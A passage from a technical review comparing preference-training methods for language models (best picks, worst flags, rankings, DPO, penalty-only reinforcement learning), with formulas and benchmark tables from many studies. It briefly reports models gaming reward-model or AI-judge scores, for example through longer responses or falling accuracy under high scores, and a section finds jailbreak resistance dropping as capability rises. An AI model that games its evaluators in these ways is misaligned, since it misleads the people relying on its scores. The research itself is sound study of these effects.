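| Copy best picks, or DPO on best against random | 68.4% | 25.4% | 5.9% | 0.4% |
| Drop the worst, copy a survivor | 33.2% | 31.4% | 24.9% | 10.5% |
| DPO on random against worst | 91.9% | 6.1% | 1.4% | 0.5% |

D is common here, so dropping one response per batch leaves a lot of it. DPO on worst flags nearly eliminates D but also makes A dominate, although the judge never said A was the best. With β = 0.1, A would be almost 600 billion times as likely as B. Pairing the worst response with a survivor or with the best pick also makes A dominate, because both ratios still have (1 − F)^(k−1) in the denominator.

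Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, work backwards from the desired model. If the chosen responses come from the reference model, DPO reaches a given target when the rejected responses have probabilities proportional to:

reference probability × (reference probability / target probability)^β

To make the worst 1% of responses a hundred times rarer and change nothing else, with β = 0.1, the formula requires that they make up about 1.6% of the rejected responses. The rest should be mostly ordinary responses. Flagging the worst response in each batch of four raises the share of the worst 1% to 3.9%, and also leaves excellent responses out of the rejected set. The dataset would need to be large, because the exponent in the formula also magnifies chance differences. If a response happens to appear 5% more often as chosen than as rejected, the optimum makes it 63% more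 likely.

*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with a perfect judge and pairs from the same batch, the gap between two responses also has no finite optimum in DPO, whatever the value of β. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes a related criticism by Azar and colleagues, who warned that DPO can lead a model to give the same response every time. They proposed a squared loss, called IPO, that gives the gap a finite target.

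### Judges who make mistakes

A few labeling errors shrink the advantage that picking the best response has over dropping the worst in filtering out very bad responses, just as they shrink the gaps between reward scores. Suppose the judge again labels 1% of batches at random, and each batch has four responses. The share of output from the worst 1% then rises from 1 in 100 million to 0.010% when the developer picks the best, and from 0.020% to 0.030% when the developer drops the worst, so the difference between the two methods falls from 20,000-fold to threefold.

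Systematic errors by the judge can reverse the comparison. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) uses the fact that best-of-n makes any response at most n times as likely. If a harmful response makes up 0.1% of the reference model's output and the judge always ranks it first, copying the best of four raises its share to about 0.4%, and DPO that aims for the best of 31 raises it to about 3%. Dropping the worst of four raises it to only 0.13%. Whether labeling the best or the worst response is safer therefore depends on whether the judge rates harmful responses poorly.

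Sriraman and Block prove that best-of-n is close to optimal for win rate if the developer chooses n well, but that misjudged pairs can do more damage as n grows. They propose choosing at random from a fixed top share of the batch, which limits how much more likely any response can become. The mildest version drops only the worst response and copies a survivor. Their guarantee concerns win rate, though, and they note that errors on a small set of responses barely affect win rate, even if those responses have extreme true rewards.

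Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, found that when a reward model selected responses to school maths problems, accuracy first improved as n increased, then fell, while the reward model's scores stayed high. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) explains that a high win rate does not reveal this decline because the win rate, judged by the reward model's own scores, can approach n/(n + 1) even as the loss in true quality grows.

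### Models that don't copy exactly

A model fine-tuned on the best picks learns to copy them only approximately. Sessa and colleagues trained a summariser to match the best of eight candidates, and imitation alone raised the quantiles of its summaries less than combining imitation with reinforcement learning did. Imitation penalises a model more for missing responses that appear in the data than for producing extra ones, so the trained model may keep producing responses that no judge selected.

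Rare responses may also be missing from the data. Pan and colleagues prove that, in an idealised setting, a DPO update leaves the probability of such a response unchanged. They focus on excellent responses that the model never learns to produce, but the same reasoning applies to harmful ones that it never learns to avoid. Real models, however, use shared parameters for all responses, so training on one response also changes the probabilities of others. In an example in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024), DPO wrongly assigns high rewards to responses outside the dataset and lowers the probability of preferred responses inside it.

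*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO can lower the average reward even with unlimited, correctly modelled data. In its example, three responses have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the model has a single adjustable number. Raising that number makes the first response more likely and the second, which is the best, less likely. Most of the comparisons are between the first and third responses, and correctly favour the first. DPO therefore raises the number, which makes the best response rarer and reduces the average reward below the reference model's.

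The choice between best picks and worst flags also determines which comparisons dominate the data, so it can affect what the model learns in the same way. More data of the same kind wouldn't help in this example, but a more flexible model would. Wills and colleagues identify a further error that neither more data nor a more flexible model can remove. DPO gives each response a single score, so if the log-odds of preferring A to B and B to C are both 1, the log-odds of preferring A to C must be 2. When judges' preferences don't add up this way, no model trained with DPO can match them all.

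All the output shares above also depend on the model behaving the same way on new prompts as on those the judge labelled. A model could copy every selected response on the labelled prompts and still produce responses like D on a prompt unlike any of them.

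## What do training experiments show about best picks, worst picks and rankings?

The formulas for DPO describe where training would end if it ran until the loss could not fall any further, but developers stop long before that. So researchers train the same model on different pairs and compare the results to find out which responses to choose and which to reject.

Researchers running training experiments rarely get the labels from people. They usually generate several responses to each prompt, score them with a reward model, and train on the highest-scoring response against the lowest. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) shows that developers still use this approach. They generated four responses per prompt, had a judge model rate most of them from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, and paired the top response with the bottom one. They also dropped pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times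 as long as the other, to keep the model from learning to favor a particular length.

A reward model can score hundreds of responses to one prompt, which no person would do. But the best and worst responses are both picked from the same set of scores, so these experiments can't show any effect of differences between how people choose the best response and how they reject the worst.

Most of these experiments measure success with AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares a model's responses to 805 questions with GPT-4 Turbo's. The model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. AI judges tend to favour long responses, so researchers also report a length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for this. Both win rates measure average helpfulness, so rare harmful responses barely affect them.

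### An early comparison

In *RS-DPO*, Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024) generated 16 responses per prompt with Llama-2-7B and trained the model with DPO on one pair from each set of 16. They tested the results on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores responses to 80 two-part questions from 1 to 10, and on 300 questions from an older version of AlpacaEval.

With prompts from a dataset of conversations, training on best-against-worst pairs raised the MT-Bench score from 5.12 to 5.34, while training on best-against-random pairs lowered it to 5.07. With prompts from a question-answering dataset, the scores were 5.24 and 5.04. AlpacaEval showed no clear difference between the two methods. Best-against-worst pairs scored 72.5% and best-against-random pairs 70.0% on the first dataset, and they scored 69.2% and 69.9% on the second, each with a standard error of about 2.6 points.

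Khaki and colleagues conclude that pairing the best response with the worst works better than pairing it with a random one, because a randomly chosen rejected response is sometimes good. Pan and colleagues cite the same results as evidence that the choice of rejected response hardly matters. The tests were too small to show which interpretation is right. Khaki and colleagues got their best results by keeping every pair whose scores differed by more than a set amount, and the advantage remained when they cut that dataset to the same size as the others.

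Another model, trained on the dataset's original human labels, had a win rate of only 65.3% on AlpacaEval. Those labels were for responses that Llama-2-7B had not written, so the lower score may be due to the source of the responses rather than the human judgments.

### How bad should the rejected response be?

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Finding the Sweet Spot* that generating more responses to choose from improves training only up to a point. With more responses, the worst one, which serves as the negative example, is worse. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a length-controlled win rate of 23.8% before preference training. Training on the best and worst of five responses raised it to 45.2%, and the best and worst of 20 raised it to 46.9%. The win rate fell to 43.0% with 60 responses and 42.0% with 400.

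To find the cause, the researchers generated 200 responses to each prompt and calculated the mean and standard deviation of their reward scores. They kept seven responses per prompt: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, the one closest to the mean, and those closest to one and two standard deviations above and below it. They built a dataset for each of the 21 possible pairings and trained four models on each dataset, or 84 models in total.

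For most of the four models, the best dataset paired a response two standard deviations above the mean with one two standard deviations below it. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this gave a length-controlled win rate of 48.2%, about 3 points higher than pairing the best and worst of five responses and 5 points higher than pairing the best and worst of all 200. Eleven of the pairings were repeated with 400 responses per prompt. The table shows the win rates in percent.

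| Rejected response | Chosen: highest of 400 | Chosen: two standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of 400 | 42.0 | 39.4 |
| Two standard deviations below the mean | 49.1 | 50.7 |
| One below | 48.3 | 48.4 |
| At the mean | 48.2 | 46.8 |
| One above | 42.3 | 35.2 |
| Two above | 28.4 | – |

Rejecting an average response worked almost as well as rejecting one that was two standard deviations below average. Rejecting the lowest-scoring response lowered results by 7 to 11 points. Rejecting a response nearly as good as the chosen one gave the weakest results, perhaps because training then makes the model less likely to write responses that are better than most of its output.

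A comparison between similar responses can be a poor training pair, even though such comparisons reveal the most about a judge's utilities. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) makes the related point that DPO uses only the chosen and rejected pairs, so a scoring rule that is good at selecting responses isn't necessarily good at building pairs.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting. If scores follow a normal curve, the expected distance between the highest and lowest is 2.3 standard deviations with five responses and 5.5 with 200, so the extremes are easy to tell apart. The size of a DPO update is proportional to σ(−m), where m is the margin by which the model already favours the chosen response, measured as in the DPO loss. This factor starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.05 when m reaches 3. Easy pairs therefore soon contribute little, and the model may learn peculiarities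 of the outliers instead of general patterns. The researchers tracked training loss on six datasets, and the one that paired best against worst reached the lowest loss but did not produce the best model, as overfitting would predict.

This argument is weak where it puts the reward model's scores into the DPO loss, which contains only the language model's probabilities. It holds only if pairs with a large difference in score are also easy for the language model to separate. Lee, Lee and Chang (2026), in *Instruction Quality Matters*, state this assumption explicitly and also argue that very poor rejected responses provide a weak signal. They looked at vague prompts, which tend to produce obvious failures, and had GPT-4o rewrite any prompt for which either of two responses scored too low. After training on the new data, Llama-3-8B had a length-controlled win rate of 18.8%, compared with 11.9%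 for the original prompts, and Mistral-7B had 14.6%, compared with 13.0%. However, rewriting prompts can also improve the chosen responses, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of better rejected ones.

Another explanation is that the best and worst responses differ in too many irrelevant ways. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, rate a pair by dividing a measure of its reward difference by a measure of how different the two texts are. The second measure is the number of word-level edits needed to turn one text into the other plus the difference in their log-probabilities. Across datasets, this ratio correlated at 0.59 with improvement on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.43 for the reward difference alone. They then selected the pair with the highest ratio from each batch, instead of the pair with the largest reward difference, and report better performance in every setting. With responses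 from LLaMA-3.2-1B, the new pairs had a 15% smaller reward difference but needed 18% fewer edits.

The worst of several hundred responses may well be broken, for example cut off or stuck in a loop. Learning to avoid these failures teaches a model little about what makes an ordinary response better.

Xiao and colleagues recommend choosing the best of all the responses and rejecting the worst of a random five. They treat the worst of five as a substitute for a response two standard deviations below the mean, although on a normal curve it averages only 1.2 below. The table suggests that this difference hardly matters, since all four models trained this way improved as the number of responses grew from 5 to 200, apart from a slight drop for one model at the end.

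The size of the benefit is less certain. Other researchers had reported 48.2% from training the same starting model on the best and worst of five responses, only 0.9 points below the 49.1% in the table. Xiao and colleagues also set β to 0.01 for this model, which is lower than usual and gave it more freedom to overfit.

On average, only about 0.5% of a model's responses are worse than the lowest-scoring of 200, which makes that response relevant to a developer worried about rare harm. Learning to avoid such responses barely raises a model's AlpacaEval score, so the result is no reason to leave them out of safety training.

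### A rough contest between best picks and worst flags

Pan and colleagues varied one member of the pair at a time. They used a reward model to sort five responses to each prompt, written by a range of models, into best, high, medium, low and worst. They then trained a version of the open model Tülu 3 8B that had already been trained on examples but not on preferences. The table shows length-controlled win rates in percent for two sets of prompts, 41,633 from UltraFeedback and 4,603 from Open Assistant 2.

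| Chosen / rejected | UltraFeedback | Open Assistant 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| Best / worst | 36.5 | 20.9 |
| Best / low | 34.5 | 19.2 |
| Best / medium | 34.2 | 19.3 |
| Best / high | 33.6 | 19.6 |
| High / worst | 30.9 | 17.4 |
| Medium / worst | 26.7 | 17.0 |
| Low / worst | 25.8 | 15.2 |

When the best of the five responses was always chosen, changing the rejected response moved the UltraFeedback result by at most 2.9 points. When the worst was always rejected, changing the chosen response moved it by up to 10.7 points. On both datasets, the worst response was the most useful one to reject. This doesn't contradict Xiao and colleagues, because the worst of five is far less extreme than the worst of 200.

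The table also allows a rough comparison of best picks with worst flags, since a developer who knows only the best response, or only the worst, can pair it with a middling one. The best pick gives 34.2% and the worst flag 26.7% on UltraFeedback, and 19.3% and 17.0% on Open Assistant 2. On both datasets, the best pick also did better by 0.9 to 1.6 points on all four other benchmarks, which cover maths, general knowledge, following instructions and truthfulness. So a best pick seems to improve average quality more than a worst flag does, at least when a reward model provides the labels and DPO does the training.

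Improving the chosen response also widens the gap between it and the rejected one, so Pan and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. Improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap about the same raised the win rate by 7.1 to 8.7 points. Widening the gap by swapping only the rejected responses raised the win rate by 0.8 to 1.4 points, even though the gap more than tripled in one case.

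If the chosen response does most of the work, copying it should be nearly as good as DPO. Pan and colleagues prove this for a special case in which the model in training keeps writing fresh rejected responses. Early in training, DPO pushes chosen responses up and rejected ones down with about equal force. But when a model's own responses are pushed down at random, the average effect is zero, because their probabilities always add up to one:

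Σ p(y)·∇log p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇1 = 0

Here p(y) is the model's probability of response y, and ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises a quantity fastest. The only remaining effect is to raise the probability of the chosen response, which is ordinary imitation. In a test on UltraFeedback, imitating the best responses gave 35.8% and this form of DPO gave 37.6%.

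The source of the rejected responses mattered more than their quality. When the model being trained generated the rejected responses for a tenth of the data, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%. When the chosen responses were low quality, the same change raised the win rate only from 25.8% to 27.7%.

### Learning from two weak responses

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) started from the same Tülu model and reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, they propose that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even if it already writes better responses than either.

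The first test counted bold headings, which Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially used an average of 5.9 times per response. Training it to imitate responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, whereas DPO on pairs that favoured three headings over two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word becoming a heading. Reversing the pairs lowered the average to 1.1. With DPO, the model learned whether to use more or fewer headings, and both averages fell outside the range of two to three in the training pairs.

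In the main experiment, Qwen 2.5 3B wrote all the chosen responses and the smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote all the rejected ones. No judge compared the responses. Training on about 265,000 such pairs raised the Tülu model's average on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, although Qwen 2.5 3B averages only 57.5. Training on Tülu 3's original preference data, which used much larger models and GPT-4o as the judge, raised it to 63.0. Pairs from the 1.5B model and an even smaller one still raised the average to 59.3.

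The researchers explain the effect with a simple classifier. Each model is a direction in space, and its accuracy depends on the cosine of the angle between its direction and the true one. Suppose the student's cosine is 0.6 and its two teachers' are 0.4 and 0.3. Copying the better teacher would pull the student towards a worse direction. But if the student moves towards the better teacher and away from the other, the net movement along the true direction is positive, because 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. The student improves if:

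(a − b)(1 − s²) − s·e > 0

Here a, b and s are the cosines for the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student, and e measures how much the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's errors. In the example, e must be below about 0.11. With many dimensions, unrelated errors are nearly perpendicular, so e is usually close to zero. Training still has to stop before the student absorbs the teachers' errors.

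Geng and colleagues also paired responses from seven sizes of Qwen model, in all 21 combinations, to train a Tülu model. Performance rose as the difference in quality between the paired responses grew to about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Raising the quality of the chosen responses helped until they were as good as the Tülu model's own, but made little difference after that. Two datasets made the model worse. In both, the largest Qwen model wrote the chosen responses and another strong model wrote the rejected ones, and the probabilities of both fell during training. The Tülu model was probably learning to avoid responses better than its own.

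These results agree with Pan and colleagues' on several points. Both groups find that widening the gap between chosen and rejected responses eventually stops helping. Pan and colleagues' weakest pairs, which matched a low-quality chosen response with the worst one, still raised the UltraFeedback win rate from 12.7% to 25.8%, as delta learning predicts. Their formula for DPO's optimum depends on the ratio of chosen to rejected probabilities, so the quality of the chosen responses need not limit how good the model can become.

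The remaining disagreement is about whether chosen responses should be better than the model's own, and it comes partly from differences in benchmarks. When Pan and colleagues replaced low-quality chosen responses with the best ones, scores rose 10.7 points on AlpacaEval but an average of only 2.9 on their other four benchmarks. Geng and colleagues average 11 benchmarks, only one of which is AlpacaEval. The choice of benchmarks can't fully explain the disagreement, because Geng and colleagues' small-model pairs reached 36.1% on AlpacaEval, almost the same as the 36.5% Pan and colleagues got by pairing the best responses with the worst, although Geng and colleagues used six times as many pairs.

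Consistency may explain the rest. The larger Qwen model tends to differ from the smaller one in similar ways across prompts, such as by showing its reasoning, which gives the Tülu model a clear direction to follow. But two models may differ consistently in style instead of quality. Huang and Goyal built a dataset that always ranked Gemma-2-9B's responses above those of Mistral-7B, a weaker model from another company. Training on it lowered LLaMA-3.2-1B's length-controlled win rate from 14.2% to 10.3%, and the model picked up stylistic habits such as using emojis. Geng and colleagues avoided much of this by pairing models from the same family.

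### Do rankings beat best picks?

All of these experiments reduce a batch to pairs. Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, developed versions of DPO that use a label on the whole batch. Let s(y) be β·log[p(y)/q(y)], the quantity that DPO compares between the chosen and rejected responses. For a best pick, their first loss is the negative logarithm of the logit probability, with s as the utility:

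loss = −log[ exp(s(best)) / Σ exp(s(y)) ]

With two responses, this is DPO. When a label names the top two in order, the loss adds the same term for the second response against those ranked below it. Longer rankings add further terms in the same way, as in the Plackett-Luce model.

Their other loss comes from a model called Mallows-RMJ, in which only a response's position matters:

P(x is picked best) = φ^d / (1 + φ + … + φ^(k−1))

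Here d is the number of responses in the batch that are better than x, and φ, between 0 and 1, measures how erratic the judge is. If φ is 0.5, the judge picks the four carpet responses 53%, 27%, 13% and 7% of the time. D gets 7% whether its advice is silly or lethal. For a best pick, the loss is:

loss = −log φ · Σ σ( s(y) − s(best) )

The sum runs over the other responses, so it roughly counts those the model still favours over the judge's pick. Each term is at most 1, which limits the damage from a wrong label. When the model disagrees with a label by a margin of 3, the update is 95% of its maximum size under DPO but only 18% of its maximum under this loss.

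Tang and Feng trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts, with a reward model as the judge. The table shows win rates in percent for the Mallows-RMJ loss with five responses per prompt.

| Label | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best pick | 39.2 | 51.2 | 36.3 |
| Top two in order | 42.0 | 53.0 | 37.2 |
| Top three in order | 41.1 | 52.6 | 37.7 |
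| Full ranking | 39.9 | 51.1 | 37.4 |

With the same number of responses, naming the top two did somewhat better than naming only the best, but a full ranking had almost no advantage. With three responses per prompt, a full ranking did slightly worse than a best pick on both AlpacaEval measures. Tang and Feng suggest that the lower positions are harder to order and add noise. Naming the top two also did worse than the best pick with the logit loss and five responses, where the length-controlled win rates were 40.1% and 41.3%. The raw win rates have standard errors of about 1.7 points, which don't include the variation between training runs. The evidence that rankings beat best picks is therefore weak, and rankings take a person more work to produce.

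Changing the loss raised the raw win rate more than changing the type of label did. DPO had a raw win rate of 40.2%. Switching to the Mallows-RMJ loss while still using pairs raised it to 48.7%, two-thirds of the total improvement to 53.0%. Most of that improvement disappears when AlpacaEval adjusts for length, so the new loss may mainly have taught the model to write longer responses. SimPO, a variant of DPO that trains on pairs without a reference model, had the highest length-controlled win rate, 44.2%.

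Splitting rankings into pairs did worse here. DPO on all the pairs implied by a top-two label reached a length-controlled win rate of 33.0%, compared with 40.1% for the logit loss on the same labels. Lee, Yi and Oh had found that splitting worked better in practice, so neither approach is reliably better.

Tang and Feng compared DPO with the Mallows-RMJ loss on top-two labels for two more models. The table again shows AlpacaEval win rates in percent.

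| Model | DPO, length-controlled | Top two, length-controlled | DPO, raw | Top two, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 41.2 | 42.0 | 40.2 | 53.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 58.0 | 55.6 | 56.1 | 59.8 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.3 | 29.6 | 19.9 | 37.6 |

Only Mistral improved substantially after the adjustment for length, and Gemma did worse. On Arena Hard, the new method gained 4.6 points on Llama, 1.0 on Gemma and 0.1 on Mistral. Tang and Feng did not test worst flags, although reversing the sign of s in their first loss would turn it into a loss for worst flags.

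### More capable but easier to jailbreak

A model can improve on all these tests while becoming less safe. Geng and colleagues ran six safety tests on their models. Three measure whether the model refuses harmful requests, and three measure whether it resists jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its refusals. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Preference data | Average of 11 capability benchmarks | Refusal | Jailbreak resistance |
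|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | 96.2 | 90.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 96.1 | 89.2 |
| Llama 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 96.5 | 82.0 |
| Tülu 3's original data | 63.0 | 95.6 | 79.1 |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 96.3 | 74.7 |

As each model became more capable, it resisted jailbreaks less, while its refusal of plainly harmful requests barely changed. Geng and colleagues point out that Qwen 3B is easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B, with a resistance score of 57.6 compared with 71.1. Always preferring the larger model's responses may therefore have taught the Tülu model to be less careful. That can't explain the 8-point drop in resistance with the Llama pairs, because the larger Llama model is harder to jailbreak than the smaller one. Geng and colleagues also suspect the prompts, which all the datasets shared. If few prompts led to responses that differed in safety, the pairs could not have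 taught the model to be safer, whichever response the developers chose.

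## Can a model learn from rejections alone?

Every method compared so far gives the model something to move towards. Even with a worst flag, the developer pairs the flagged response with another one or trains the model to copy the responses that weren't flagged. A developer could also use the rejected response by itself and train the model to write it less often. Because probabilities add up to one, the model will then write something else more often, and the label doesn't specify what that should be.

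### Where the probability goes

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible next token a score called a logit, and the token's probability is the exponential of its logit divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) derived how training changes these logits in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. If the model wrote a token with probability p and the response was wrong, training lowers that token's logit in proportion to 1 − p and raises every other token's logit in proportion to its own probability. If the response was right, training moves the logits in the opposite directions.

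In a school problem, Alice has 3 apples, buys 2 more and gives 1 away. The model has written "3", and the next token could be ×, +, − or a stray #. Both 3 + 2 − 1 and 3 − 1 + 2 are correct, while 3 × 2 is a mistake. In the table, one fairly large update penalising × changes the logits of ×, +, − and # by −0.6, +0.3, +0.2 and +0.1, and one rewarding + changes them by −0.4, +0.7, −0.2 and −0.1.

| Next token | Before | After penalising × | After rewarding + |
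|---|---|---|---|
| × (wrong) | 40% | 22.4% | 23.8% |
| + (right) | 30% | 41.4% | 53.6% |
| − (right) | 20% | 24.9% | 14.5% |
| # (stray) | 10% | 11.3% | 8.0% |

Both updates make the mistake less likely by about the same amount. But rewarding + also takes probability away from −, which is just as correct, and repeated rewards would leave the model with a single way of solving the problem. Penalising × makes both correct tokens more likely, but also the stray #, because a penalty contains no information about which alternatives are good. The method therefore relies on the model already preferring the good ones.

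Zhu and colleagues say the freed probability goes to the alternatives in proportion to their existing probabilities. The logits rise in exactly this proportion, but the probabilities do so only roughly. If × had disappeared, the other three tokens would have split its probability 50%, 33% and 17%. In the update above, they split the freed probability 65%, 28% and 7%, so the most likely token gains more than its proportional share. This is harmless here but becomes a serious problem when the rejected token is rare.

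Two features of the penalty protect what the model has already learned. First, a wrong response still contains plenty of ordinary grammar, but if the model gives a token a probability of 99%, the factor 1 − p is only 0.01, so the penalty barely changes that probability. Second, once the model stops making a mistake, there are no more wrong responses to penalise, so the updates stop.

### Learning mathematics from wrong responses

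Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset. The model wrote eight responses to each problem, and a program checked whether the final answer was right. One version of the model learned only from its right responses and another only from its wrong ones. For comparison, they also trained versions with PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms that use both right and wrong responses. They measured how often each version solved a problem on the first attempt, and how often at least one of 256 attempts succeeded. The table shows the results in percent for the MATH test problems and for AIME 2025, a harder competition.

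| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME, 1 attempt | AIME, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right responses only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong responses only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both, PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Both, GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, rewards cut to a tenth | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

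On MATH, a model trained only on wrong responses scored within a point of PPO on the first attempt. A model trained only on right responses did nearly as well on the first attempt, but with 256 attempts it solved fewer problems than before training. It had become more reliable at problems it could already solve but had lost some of its less common ways of solving problems. AIME has only 30 problems, so the difference between 53.3% and 46.7% is only two problems.

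The researchers also trained Qwen3-4B in a mode that skips its usual long reasoning. Training on wrong responses alone raised its first-attempt accuracy on MATH to 94.0%, about the same as GRPO, while training on right responses alone brought no improvement. But the model scored 94.5% with long reasoning switched on before this training, so the penalties brought out an ability it already had.

*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why rewards narrow a model's output. First, a correct response is more likely to get a reward if the model already writes it often. In batches of eight attempts, a route the model takes 30% of the time shows up at least once in 94% of batches, while a route it takes 1% of the time shows up in 8%. Second, a rewarded response gains probability in proportion to what it already had.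 This second reason explains less than it seems to, because proportional gains leave the ratio between two correct responses unchanged. Most of the narrowing in the paper's simplified model must therefore come from routes that never got a reward. Penalties spread the remaining errors more evenly, because the most common errors lose the most probability. The paper's remedy, a larger reward for correct responses that the model rarely writes, improved results for both single and repeated attempts, by up to 6.7% on one competition.

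### Where rejections alone fail

Learning from wrong responses alone works less well on other models. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on three models for 300 training steps, using a different set of mathematics problems. For learning from both right and wrong responses, it used DAPO, a refinement of GRPO.

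Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which both studies used, on only right or only wrong responses improved it, but less than training on both. With up to 32 attempts, training on penalties alone matched DAPO but did not beat it. On a version of Qwen that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, training on either kind of response alone made the model progressively worse. On Qwen3-8B-Base, a general model without that preparation, training on only right responses made the model stop reasoning and guess the final answer, while training on only wrong responses gradually made its text garbled.

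The example with the stray # would lead us to expect this garbled text. Each penalty moves some probability from likely tokens to others, and if training never rewards anything, nothing pulls the model back towards sensible writing. Zhu and colleagues had seen a milder version of this, in which performance declined after hundreds of steps of penalties alone, but not when they kept a tenth of the usual reward. The two studies' findings are therefore more compatible than their conclusions suggest. Penalties alone can work for a while on a model that already has strong habits in the subject, and Zhu and colleagues tested mainly such models.

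Penalties did have one consistent advantage, on new problems. For the model that had imitated DeepSeek-R1, penalising wrong responses hurt performance on the training problems more than training on right responses did, but hurt performance on new problems less. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) reports something similar after splitting DPO into its upward and downward parts. The upward part accounted for most of the effect on data like the training set, where the downward part had no clear effect, but the downward part shaped the model's behaviour on unfamiliar data later in training.

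Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EAPO*, made the comparison on open-ended medical questions, where no program can check the response. They trained Qwen3-8B on two Chinese datasets and had it write four responses per question. They scored each response with a formula that combined its format, its similarity to a reference response and an AI judge's opinion of its reasoning. Responses that scored at or above the average for their batch counted as positive and the others as negative. The table shows the test results, where higher is better.

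| Dataset and training | Word overlap with reference | Similarity in meaning | AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urology, positive only | 0.293 | 0.940 | 0.738 |
| Urology, negative only | 0.327 | 0.971 | 0.702 |
| Urology, both | 0.312 | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| General medicine, positive only | 0.147 | 0.688 | 0.783 |
| General medicine, negative only | 0.194 | 0.792 | 0.544 |
| General medicine, both | 0.186 | 0.783 | 0.649 |

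Training with penalties alone brought the responses closer to the reference than training with rewards alone, but the judge gave their reasoning lower scores. The gap was large in general medicine, where penalties alone scored 0.544 and rewards alone scored 0.783. This is a reason for caution about training only on rejections, because a response can resemble a doctor's text and still rest on poor reasoning.

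Zeng and colleagues varied the weights and found the best results when negative responses counted five times as much as positive ones. The evidence for that exact ratio is thin. With penalties at full weight, word overlap was 0.327 with no reward, 0.263 with a reward weight of 0.05, 0.322 with 0.1 and 0.337 with 0.2. There is no obvious reason why a tiny reward would do so much harm and a slightly larger one would undo it, so much of this variation is probably noise. Two other groups also weighted penalties more heavily than rewards, but by different factors. Tang and colleagues got their best results on mathematics with a factor of two, and Zhu and colleagues used a factor of ten without testing many others.

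### A wrong response and a worst response

The labels in the mathematics experiments are absolute, like thumbs labels and unlike worst flags, and the difference matters for the result.

Penalties on wrong responses stop when the model no longer makes mistakes. But if a judge flags the worst response in every batch, a model that always solves the problem correctly would still receive a penalty for one of its correct responses. Zhu and colleagues point out the same issue with reward models. Developers often measure these models' scores against the batch average, so a response's score can change from positive to negative merely because the rest of its batch got better.

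Zeng and colleagues did use such a relative standard, so their study is the closest of the three to worst flags. But they penalised every response below the average, not just the worst one, and their scores came from a formula. None of these studies tested worst flags from people.

Which wrong response the model learns from also matters. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites Hamdan and Yuret (2025), who found that near misses teach a model much more than random mistakes. It proposes training a separate model to write plausible but wrong reasoning. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) found that the benefit of adding wrong responses depends on which ones the developer adds as well as how many. People who flag the worst response in a large batch tend to pick the most obvious failure instead of a near miss.

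### Using only the rejected half of human labels

In *Negating Negatives*, Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024) kept only the rejected response from each pair. They dropped the preferred responses because many of those in the safety datasets they examined were themselves harmful, only less so than the alternative. Training on such pairs makes some harmful responses more likely.

Lowering the probability of those responses and doing nothing else risks wrecking the model, so their method, Distributional Dispreference Optimization, adds responses that the model writes itself. The loss is:

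loss = −log σ( (β/K)·Σ log[p(own)/q(own)] − α·log[p(rejected)/q(rejected)] )

The sum runs over K of the model's own responses, and α and β set the strength of the two parts. This is the DPO loss with an average over many responses in place of the single chosen response. If a few of these responses are harmful, the others dilute their effect.

The study trained Alpaca-7B, an early open model, on about 14,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, with 11 of the model's own responses to each. Reward models scored harmfulness and helpfulness, and GPT-4 compared each trained model with the original. The win rates leave out ties, which were common.

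| Training | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Alpaca | 1.36 | −11.86 | – |
| Rejected only, direct penalty | 1.21 | −12.01 | 20.1% |
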